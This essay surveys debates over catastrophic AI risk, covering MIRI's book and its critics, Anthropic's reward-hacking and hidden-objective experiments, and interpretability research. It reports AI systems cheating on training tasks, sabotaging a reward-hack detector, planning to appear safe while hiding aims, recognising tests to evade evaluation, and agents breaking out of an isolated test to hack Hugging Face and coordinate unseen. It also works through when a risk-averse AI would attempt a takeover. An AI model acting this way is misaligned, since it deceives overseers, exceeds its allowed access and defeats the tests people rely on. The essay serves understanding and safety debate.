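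The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, which nobody had trained it to commit. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning in 50% of responses included plans to appear safe while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the code for their own research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

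They then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, which adjusts a model based on people's preferences between chat answers. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when acting on its own with software tools. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

The oddest remedy was to change one line in the model's training instructions to one that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the researchers' measure of its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Amodei gives the wording as "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", followed by the explanation that this helps Anthropic to understand its training environments. He thinks the change worked because the model no longer had a reason to see itself as a "bad person".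 In his view, it had previously cheated after being told not to, decided that it must be a bad person, and then behaved as one would.

Amodei says the change "solved" the problem, which somewhat overstates a reduction of 75 to 90%. He also answers critics who find such experiments artificial by pointing out that this one used Anthropic's real training environments. But the researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can spread into sabotage during realistic training. It doesn't show how often this happens when nobody sets it up.

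For Amodei, the result fits the theory of personas well. The model's misconduct followed a pattern that people recognise from one another, rather than being a random draw from all possible goals, and once researchers had guessed the pattern they found a simple remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the same facts in support of their own view. Nobody had asked for sabotage. Safety training made the model behave well in chat but left the fault in place elsewhere, so tests run only in chat would have missed it. A sensible person would have tried telling the model firmly not to cheat, and the remedy was to do the opposite.

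Later work has made the remedy look less reliable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) again found that misalignment rose in models that learned to reward hack, but not in models that never did. Instructions that presented hacking as acceptable kept misalignment scores close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers then tried to teach a model, through invented documents, that reward hacking was compatible with good conduct. The model expressed that belief when asked, kept to it under hostile prompting and in debate, and described its own hacking more favourably, but the training did not protect it from misalignment.

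The failure counts against the simplest version of Amodei's explanation. If the model became misaligned because it believed that cheats are bad people, teaching it otherwise should have helped. Perhaps the belief was too shallow to matter during training, as the title suggests, or perhaps the one-line instruction works for some other reason. In either case, the model's stated beliefs poorly predicted how training would change it.

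*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment "behind contextual triggers", so that the model behaves well until something in its situation sets off the misconduct. A remedy that seems to work in general tests may therefore have taught the model to misbehave only in certain circumstances, and developers would have to guess which ones. This matters because people use the model in millions of different situations, some of which could trigger the misconduct.

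### Human faults, alien faults and the charge that nothing could refute MIRI

The book's online supplement lists cases as evidence for a theory of "alien drives". They include Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, a period when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They conclude that the cases better fit a theory of "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare in AI models, as it is in people.

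Judging by the list, they have the stronger argument. The behaviours look like ones that models could have picked up from human writing, which Amodei's theory would also predict. But humanlike drives are only moderately reassuring, because a person who suddenly became far more powerful than everybody else might do terrible things with ordinary human motives. Barnett and colleagues respond that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. The argument works if the similarity is real. If the AI merely behaves like a person in the situations that people have tested, we still don't know what it would do elsewhere.

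Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the strange behaviour of models when users give them odd inputs designed to break their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues say this reveals little, because there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligence's inputs. The Mink example suggests a reply. A powerful AI would choose many of its own inputs and look for whatever satisfied its drives most strongly. It could end up searching for extreme cases much as an adversary would, and finding something like Mink's strings of nonsense.

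Barnett and colleagues argue more generally that nothing could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They say that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it "over and over and over" until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work of planning to poison the office. The colleague's friendliness could be part of the plan, but the critics say nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

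The comparison ignores that people who trust a colleague already know a great deal about humans in general, and that the colleague has not been trained until no unfriendly acts remained. Still, it exposes a problem for MIRI's argument. MIRI expects weak AIs to behave well whether their goals are good or bad, so it cannot count bad behaviour as strong support for its theory and dismiss good behaviour as noise.

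Researchers can already test parts of the theory. If training produces only surface behaviour, good conduct that a model learns in one setting should fail to carry over to others. In Anthropic's experiment, it did fail to carry over when the safety training used only chat, as MIRI would expect. It carried over much better when the researchers made the safety training more varied, which counts somewhat against MIRI. Tests like these can show how well training generalises in current models, but they cannot directly test what a superintelligence would do, and the book's claim that everyone would die depends on that.

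### Whether a near miss is survivable

MIRI's next premise is that a superintelligence would still be fatal even if training worked fairly well and gave it goals close to the intended ones. Whether this is true depends on how much the AI controls and on the shape of its preferences, and a small calculation can separate these two factors.

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources to divide between two things people care about, *a* and *b*. People need both, so the value of a division to them is the square root of *a* × *b*. The best division is 50 units each, which has a value of 50. Now suppose an AI cares only about *a*. If it can move 5 units from *b* to *a*, the value falls to √(55 × 45), or about 49.7, which people would hardly notice. If it can move 20 units, the value is 45.8, and if it can move 40, the value is 30. If it can move all 50, the value is zero.

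The AI's mistake was the same in each case. Small shifts away from the best division make little difference, so a weak AI with a badly wrong goal does hardly any damage. As the AI becomes more powerful, the damage grows faster than its power.

An AI that ignores *b* altogether is not much of a near miss, however. Suppose instead that the AI cares about both things, gives them slightly or greatly different weights, and controls everything:

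| What the AI maximises | Units for *a* | Units for *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ln *a* + 0.5 ln *b* (the right goal) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b* | 60 | 40 | 49.0 |
| 0.99 ln *a* + 0.01 ln *b* | 99 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.51 *a* + 0.49 *b* | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 *a* + 0.01 *b* | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply when there is very little of something and flattens out when there is a lot, so an AI with preferences of this kind always keeps some of *b*. Even a weight of only 1% on *b* leaves one unit of it, and the outcome is bad but not empty. With linear preferences, where every unit counts the same, the AI gives everything to whichever thing it weights more, so a weighting of 51 to 49 ends as badly as 99 to 1. Whether a near miss is survivable therefore depends more on the shape of the preferences than on how close the weights are to the right ones.

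MacAskill and MIRI disagree partly about how far training decides what a model wants. MacAskill distinguishes AIs that are imperfectly aligned, as he thinks current models are, from AIs whose misalignment would be catastrophic. He also argues that an AI with the wrong goals might be safe if it were averse to risk, and that people might strike bargains with it. For example, suppose an AI cares only about how much it has of some resource, *a*. It can have 55 units without a fight, or try to take over and end up with 100 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. An AI that values every unit equally would try once its chance of success passed about 55%. A risk-averse AI that maximises the expected value of ln *a* would wait until its chance passed about 87%.

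Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that restraint may not be the safe choice for the AI, because people left in charge might retrain it or build a less cautious rival. Suppose the cautious AI has a 20% chance of ending up with 1 unit if it does nothing. It would then attempt a takeover once its chance of success reached about 70%. If AIs keep getting more capable, their chances will eventually pass any of these thresholds. An aversion to risk therefore delays a takeover attempt, and the value of that delay depends on what people do in the meantime.

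Bensinger also doubts that bargains would last, because an AI that didn't value keeping its word for its own sake would lose its reason to do so once it could take over. MacAskill answers the worry that people might be unable to make deals with AIs at all by saying that "the right response is to make sure that we can". Training would then have to instil honesty too, which leads back to the dispute over how far training decides what a model wants. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", but he disagrees with the book about how close to certain the disaster is and whether a halt is the right response.

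Barnett and colleagues would expect an AI in the upper rows of the table. On their account, training gives a model humanlike values, and most people don't stop caring about one thing because they value another slightly more. They would also expect developers to notice an AI that was moving units towards *a* and to correct it long before it controlled everything. The second expectation depends on a separate premise, that corrections to weaker models hold for stronger ones.

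*Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, raises a different difficulty for MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize human superiority over animals, but they don't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. One explanation is that many people care about monkeys a little, and monkeys need very little of what people have. A superintelligence might treat people the same way.

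A simple example gives this some support. An AI that maximises *a* + 10 ln *b* always wants more of *a*, but it values each extra unit of *b* less than the one before. It gives *b* 10 units whether it has 100 to divide or 10,000, so *b*'s share falls from a tenth to a thousandth. This is the pattern Yudkowsky describes, in which nearly everything goes to the desire that levels off last. But if *b* is the food, land and freedom that people need, and 10 units are enough, then people survive and may even live well. Humanity would still have lost almost all of its possible future, which many people would call a catastrophe.

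MIRI replies that the example is too optimistic, because the AI in it cares about the right two things and only weighs them wrongly. Yudkowsky does not expect training to get that close with current methods. He expects an AI to pick up rough versions of what people value, which match the real things in training but are very different in their most extreme forms. In the example, *b* might then stand for something that merely resembled human welfare while the AI was weak. Mink with its one minor complication has this fault. It cares about having someone to talk to, but it fills the world with chat partners it has made itself.

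## Do lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones?

While Mink was weak, its odd tastes would have done little harm. Its makers could have noticed them, retrained the model and carried on. Most engineering relies on this kind of trial and error, and so do AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it works for weak models, but in chapter 10 of their book they argue that it fails when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone.

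### Before and after

Adler's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published under the same title, quotes the book's main statement of the problem. Before what the book calls "the gap," an AI is too weak to kill everyone and too weak to stop people from changing its goals. After the gap, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. According to the book, "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," but they have to work after it, on the first attempt.

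Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the authors don't consider alignment impossible. They think people could solve it by trial and error, as they solved flight. Some of the pioneers who jumped off hilltops died, and others learned from their crashes. But the authors think that if an attempt to align a superintelligence failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

The authors' dividing line combines two abilities that an AI might acquire at different times. An AI could learn to resist correction, by hiding its goals or copying itself to computers outside its developers' control, well before it could kill everyone. Adler thinks people could not switch off an AI that had spread across the internet like a virus. He adds that the writer Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI, also expects an AI to escape this way at some point but doubts that it would lead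 to extinction. If Lee is right, people could lose control of an AI and survive to study what went wrong.

Developers might also hope to watch for early signs of bad goals and switch the system off in time. Adler replies that the warning system would have to work the first time it was needed. He is torn, because adding some robustness seems possible, but he would not want to bet on it with so much at stake.

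How much a warning system helps depends on whether its detectors miss the same models. Suppose developers have three detectors, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same model only 0.1% of the time. If all three rely on how the model behaves in tests, a dangerous model that behaves well in tests will get past all three, and the second and third add nothing.

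### Space probes, reactors and computer security

The book compares alignment with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to take back.

A space probe is the closest match to the before-and-after argument. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere on Earth, and they can't send anyone to repair the probe after launch. Adler's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its engineers had not anticipated something about the landing. But probe engineers have an exact theory of how their craft will move, which AI developers lack, and they can pay for another attempt with a few hundred million dollars. A probe also has no aims of its own, so it won't behave well in ground tests in order to get launched.

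In a nuclear reactor, a small excess can quickly get out of hand. When an atom of fuel splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes exactly one more on average, the reactor runs steadily. If each causes 1.01, the reaction is 2.7 times as strong after a hundred rounds and about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand. AI might grow in a similar way if each generation of models helps to build a better one. Adler notes the important difference that nuclear scientists know the exact rate at which a reaction runs away, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI becomes immensely dangerous. Another difference is that reactor accidents have left survivors, so engineers could modify the other reactors of the same design after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

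Computer security is hard because attackers look for the strange request that nobody thought to try, and a program that handles every ordinary request correctly may still fail on it. A misaligned AI would search in the same way for gaps in whatever its developers had built to contain it, so a long record of normal behaviour would be poor evidence that no gap existed. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares on how hard the problem is, but it is weaker support for their claim that there is only one attempt, because security engineers often recover from break-ins and learned much of what they know from them.

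In each of these fields, people learned from failures that didn't kill everyone. The comparisons show that first attempts at hard problems often fail, but not that an AI will ever put people in a position where they can't recover from the first failure. The authors need their other premises to support that claim.

### Scaling in steps

AI companies hope to avoid a single decisive attempt by moving in small steps. They train a model somewhat more capable than the last, test it for dangerous abilities and misconduct, correct the faults they find, and release it, sometimes to a few customers first. They apply what they learn to the next model. They also sort their models by risk level and add safeguards as the level rises. Adler noted in his review that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently placed models in new levels.

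Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that alignment failures in testing forced OpenAI to pull the model that would have been GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. The company offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the meantime. By early December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*).

Apollo 10 is a better precedent for the companies than the Mars Polar Lander. Before anyone landed on the Moon, its crew flew a lunar module to about 15 kilometres above the surface and came back. That left only the last stretch of the descent, the landing and the take-off untested before Apollo 11. Staged tests can reduce what is left untested, even if they cannot eliminate it.

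How well this works depends on the weakest step. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each step is a new generation of models, and each percentage is the chance that developers catch that generation's new faults in time.

| Invented case | Chance that every step goes well |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 99% each | 90% |
| Nine steps at 99% and one at 10% | 9% |
| A hundred steps at 99% each | 37% |
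| A hundred steps at 99.9% each | 90% |

The dispute is mostly between the first two rows. Amodei thinks of AI development as something like the first row, where each step has a risk that more care can reduce. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the step that crosses the line is far riskier than the others, and they would put its chance of success much lower than 10%. Developers learn almost nothing about that step from succeeding at the other nine.

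The last two rows show that smaller steps aren't enough on their own. Splitting ten steps into a hundred reduces the total danger only if each step becomes much safer. If the danger per step stays the same, the total rises.

The bad step is worth worrying about even for someone unsure whether it exists. If the first row has a 70% chance of being correct and the second has a 30% chance, the overall chance of success is about 66%. Making the bad step as safe as the others would raise that to about 90%, whereas making all the 99% steps perfect would raise it only to about 73%.

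### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Clara Collier takes the risk of superintelligent AI seriously, but she is critical of the book in *More Was Possible*, her review in the magazine Asterisk. She thinks the claim that humanity gets only one shot rests on an unstated claim that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She says this would make sense if AI shot up from below human ability to far above it, which people in the field call a fast takeoff. She objects that fast takeoff plays a major role in the book's story about Sable, but the introduction gives the idea only two sentences and the authors never defend it.

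Collier argues that people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is quick. She points out that AI has so far improved fairly predictably as developers have scaled up their models. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent plenty of time there. Collier adds that even *AI 2027*, a scenario she calls relatively extreme, forecasts several competing AIs becoming more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them.

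Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. The book's definition of the line supports him, because it concerns what an AI can do and not how quickly it got there, so an AI that improves slowly can cross it too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander makes a similar point about intelligence in general. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point this intelligence will exceed that of humans. He says his argument needs nothing more complicated.

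But even if a model crosses the line, MIRI still has to answer Kraus's point that, without a sudden jump, the last model before the line would be a good guide to the first one after it. That would be true unless crossing the line changed how models behave.

A small gain in ability could cause a large change in behavior if the model already had goals that people would object to. Such a model has a reason to behave well while people can retrain it or shut it down, and it loses that reason once they can't. Its abilities might grow by only 1% between those two situations.

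So Yudkowsky seems to be right that his argument doesn't need a jump. Without one, it depends more heavily on the claim that training produces bad goals, and on models being able to hide those goals and tell roughly when they are strong enough to act. Collier is right that this is hard to reconcile with near certainty. With gradual progress, developers would have a long series of models in which to look for hidden goals, and the earlier ones would be clumsy at hiding them.

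Collier also doubts that the book's argument depends much on AI being "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky had already reached the book's conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. Collier says that Soares, at least, still believed this in 2022. If this is true, it hardly matters how people made the original, weaker AI.

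This is a serious problem for the way the book presents its case, but less so for its conclusion. Two separate arguments can support the same conclusion, and an AI whose first goals nobody chose is a worse starting point for self-improvement than one whose goals an engineer wrote down. But the shared description of AIs as grown is less central to MIRI's view than the order of the chapters suggests, because someone could refute the chapter on growing AIs without refuting Yudkowsky's older argument.

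Collier also sees a problem in how the authors use present-day AI. The best evidence that superintelligence is possible is that today's AIs are good and keep getting better. The authors rely on that evidence but also hold that research on today's AIs is useless for controlling later ones. Collier thinks this makes their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The authors can answer that evidence of AIs becoming more capable need not show how to control them, just as a chart can show a doctor that an infection is spreading without showing how to treat it. But they have to explain why research on current models teaches so little about control, and their main answer is the claim about the line.

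### How quickly the steps come

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the core message of Amodei's January essay, that AI carries massive risks that humanity may not handle well, but he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is much higher than Amodei implies. His main complaint is that Amodei draws too much from evidence about current models. Greenblatt argues that once AIs do AI research themselves, a single year might bring many years' or even decades' worth of progress. Developers might be using very different methods by the end of that year, so tests on today's models would be only weak evidence about the new ones.

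He also expects AIs far beyond human ability to be much better at pursuing long-range goals. They would be hard to supervise, because people might not understand an AI's actions even after a long investigation.

On this view, progress can be smooth and still leave developers unprepared. If ten years of progress happened in one, researchers would have about five weeks to study a generation of models they would otherwise have studied for a year. They would not finish tests that take months, such as watching how a model behaves when millions of people use it, before the next generation arrived.

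Greenblatt's criticism fits the January essay better than what Amodei has written since. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports that by September Amodei was warning that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Pacing would give researchers more weeks with each generation of models, which addresses the criticism about time. It doesn't address the rest of the criticism, because extra time with a weaker model is useful only if the results carry over to the stronger one.

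The evidence on speed is mixed. A popular measure from the research organisation METR tracks the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at least half the time. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* calls the gains "startlingly regular", with the figure doubling eight times, from about four minutes to about 17 hours in April 2026. METR's tasks then became too easy to give an accurate reading, so the chart can't show whether a jump followed, which is where one would be most interesting.

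In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks the chart makes AI look more capable than it is. He compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks are messier than those in a benchmark. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AIs at OpenAI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict, and the gap is widening.

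Others interpret the events of the same autumn very differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

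Averages can also hide jumps in particular skills. According to MIRI's account of the year, Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its model Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged organisations to move quickly to new kinds of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz responded by warning that AI will gain new abilities in ways people did not anticipate. A jump in hacking matters more to the before-and-after argument than a smooth average does, because breaking out of a company's computers is one of the abilities that would move an AI from "before" to "after".

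### The incidents of 2026

The first large real-world cases in this dispute came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several advanced models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the agents got out onto the open internet. Hindustan Times reports that they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

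Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents, which were also supposed to be isolated from one another, found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI had not anticipated. They hacked part of OpenAI's own infrastructure too. OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it. Amodei has said that smaller incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

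The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test that the company had nothing to do with. That motive was not especially alien, and the model in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment had learned to cheat in much the same way. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm it.

The agents also seem to have understood that they were taking a test, since they went looking for material connected with it. Recognising the test gave them a reason to behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. But these agents were trying to raise a score based on successful hacks, and a model that thought someone was judging its conduct might act differently.

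The usual worry is still serious because companies depend on tests to catch faults at each step. Amodei has acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests, which can make faults much harder to detect. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in one test out of 20 when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 tests, the developers have a 99.4% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognises 95 of them, the chance falls to 23%, and at that rate of recognition the developers would need about 1,800 tests to get back to 99%. If it recognises every test, adding more won't reveal the fault.

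So test awareness could turn a 99% step into a 23% step without any jump in the model's other abilities. There would be no warning, because the test results would look better than before.

### How each side reads the year

On 16 September 2026, exactly a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published *One Year Closer* with their MIRI colleague Sabien. The essay (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the year as a series of AI escapes that people found out about late. By its account, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, their online activity grew in June, and in July they began to hack other companies. It also describes a similar incident at Anthropic in which the AI manipulated people. According to the essay, OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and in August it turned out that things had been much worse.

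The essay borrows the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations" that started up and were wiped out over the summer. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents worked together to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders, and looked into their own mortality. The book predicts several of these behaviours in an AI that pursues almost any goal, since it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down.

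A day earlier, Soares had repeated MIRI's view in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that extinction is the most likely outcome. He added that a slightly weaker view, that the chance of human extinction is 10% or more if companies rush, had gone mainstream among AI researchers. His position had not changed over the summer, but he could point to more people who had moved closer to it.

Lab leaders also moved, though towards pacing rather than a halt. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the companies were racing to build something that "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him more than he disagreed. Amodei also called Anthropic a "most responsible player" and said that Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry's pace. He proposed that outside evaluators should have access like that of employees and should examine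 training processes as well as finished models. This would address one weakness the summer exposed, that a company can fail to see what its own agents are doing.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is more relaxed. According to Mowshowitz, Huang regards safety as an engineering problem like any other and expects the labs to solve it. Mowshowitz adds that Huang becomes a safety hawk if he supposes the labs can't solve it, because he is used to chips, which have to be safe and work every time. Engineers do make chips reliable, but they design every circuit and can simulate a chip before anyone manufactures it, whereas AI developers grow a model and then try to find out how it works.

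To the lab leaders, the year seems to show that scaling in steps works. The models were able to do something alarming but nothing irreversible. People found out, investigated, paused some of the work and changed their plans. On this reading, the incidents were the early failures that Yudkowsky and Soares say developers won't get when the stakes are highest.

MIRI can answer that these failures happened in the easier case, with weak agents, and the safeguards still did not hold. Developers had deliberately isolated the agents and were measuring their hacking skills, so they had every reason to expect a break-out attempt. If a company can miss a break-out by agents that leave traces all over the internet, it would be unwise to rely on it to notice one by an AI that covers its tracks better. The incidents were recoverable because the agents were weak, and further progress will make agents stronger.

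Both readings of July can be correct, because one concerns how much damage the agents did and the other concerns how well the controls worked. But they lead to different forecasts. If the labs are right, their own tests should catch a growing share of faults as models improve, as OpenAI's tests caught faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. If MIRI is right, more of the news about faults should come from outsiders, as it did when Hugging Face told OpenAI about its agents. Reports of misconduct could also become rarer, which would be the hardest result to interpret, because models that had stopped misbehaving and models that had learned not to get caught would produce the same record.

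## Can interpretability catch up in time?

If researchers could see what happens inside a model, they could tell whether it has stopped misbehaving or has only learned not to get caught. This is a large part of why Amodei wants better interpretability. In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

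### Amodei's forecast and its dates

Amodei gave dates in that essay, which makes his case easier to check than most arguments about AI risk. In April 2025, he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. With this "MRI for AI", developers would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, try to correct them with further training, and scan again. Anthropic also set a nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

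If these dates are right, the models will arrive three to nine years before the scanner. Amodei called this a race and asked for more interpretability researchers. He hoped chip export controls would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, but that alone would not close the gap. His plan works only if very powerful AI comes later than his earliest date, or if the cruder tools available in 2027 are good enough.

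Dario Amodei argues that the race between interpretability and model intelligence is not all or nothing, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems and so improves the odds. That is true if a typical undetected fault does limited damage. On MIRI's view, one undetected fault in a superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, so a tool that finds most faults is worth much less.

The 2027 goal is also hard to check. To know whether a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers would need to know how many problems the model has, including those nobody has found. They can know this only if they planted the problems themselves.

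### Features, superposition and circuits

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations change. Activations are the numbers that the model's neurons, its small units of calculation, produce as it processes a text. Researchers read them to find out what the model is representing at that moment.

Early work on image-recognition networks made this look manageable. Olah and others found neurons that responded to wheels, and a neuron that detected cars partly by responding to wheels underneath. When Anthropic's researchers tried the same with language models, they found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

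They settled on superposition as the explanation, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey from September 2026, gives a toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons give three pairs, while 1,000 neurons give 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

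This way of storing concepts is ambiguous. "Cat" and "chair" together make all three neurons fire, but so do "chair" and "bread". The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once, which is usually true because a given sentence concerns very few of the things a model knows about.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It converts the model's activations, which are thousands of numbers, into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Then it has to rebuild the original activations from that list alone. The usual training objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

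error in rebuilding + (penalty × total activity in the long list)

The first term keeps the list accurate, and the second forces the network to use few entries. If the model does combine a few concepts at a time, the network can make the two terms' total smallest by giving each concept its own entry. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each one means by looking at the text that activates it. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

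Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behavior and was more than a label people had attached to a pattern.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. People could not label 30 million features by hand, so Anthropic uses AI systems instead.

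Features show which concepts are active in a model, and circuits show how one concept leads to another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature through a circuit that represents location, and "Texas" and "capital" then activate "Austin". A model that had memorised the answer could produce "Austin" without activating "Texas", so the circuit shows that the model takes two steps. By April 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

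### The hunt for a planted fault

Knowing that a model represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin" does not make anyone safer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic to test whether its researchers could find a fault that mattered. One group planted a fault in a model and asked other groups to find it.

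The fault involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during post-training in place of a human judge. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper that studies the same model again, the researchers trained the model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy those biases in its answers and to hide this from users. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe might get one with chocolate in it and have no reason to suspect anything.

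The investigating teams had to work out what was wrong with the model. The experiment compared teams that could only question it with teams that could look inside it. According to Amodei, multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

This was a success against a model that was trying to hide something, but the task was easier than the one developers face because the teams knew there was a fault to find. A company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is one, so it also has to decide when to stop looking. Amodei credits interpretability in only some of the successful investigations, so the overall result doesn't show how much the tools added to ordinary questioning.

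People had also thought of this fault and could describe it in a sentence. Pleasing a biased judge is a familiar human motive. A preference for particular strings of nonsense, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares give their fictional chatbot Mink, would be harder to recognise, even for a team looking directly at it.

### Nanda's change of mind

Sparse autoencoders disappointed many early enthusiasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different maps. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. For example, one labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

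Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, had hoped for much more. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He blamed "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and did not think researchers could realistically understand enough of them to give the robust guarantees some people want.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced in December that his team at Google DeepMind had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller test problems with checkable results. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail.

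The linear probe is one of the simple methods. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it was "really boring" but worked. Suppose a model has three neurons, and their average activations when it processes text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These three numbers define a direction. To test for "cat" in a new text, researchers measure how closely the new activations match that direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.99, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score 0.10. Real models have thousands of neurons, but the calculation is the same.

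A probe finds only the concepts researchers already thought to look for, and it doesn't explain how the model uses them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of Nanda's approach, objects that judging research by such results will favour raising scores over understanding models. That is a fair worry for anyone who wants a theory of how models work. Nanda thinks nobody will get a complete theory, so he would rather have several partial checks that together make people more confident.

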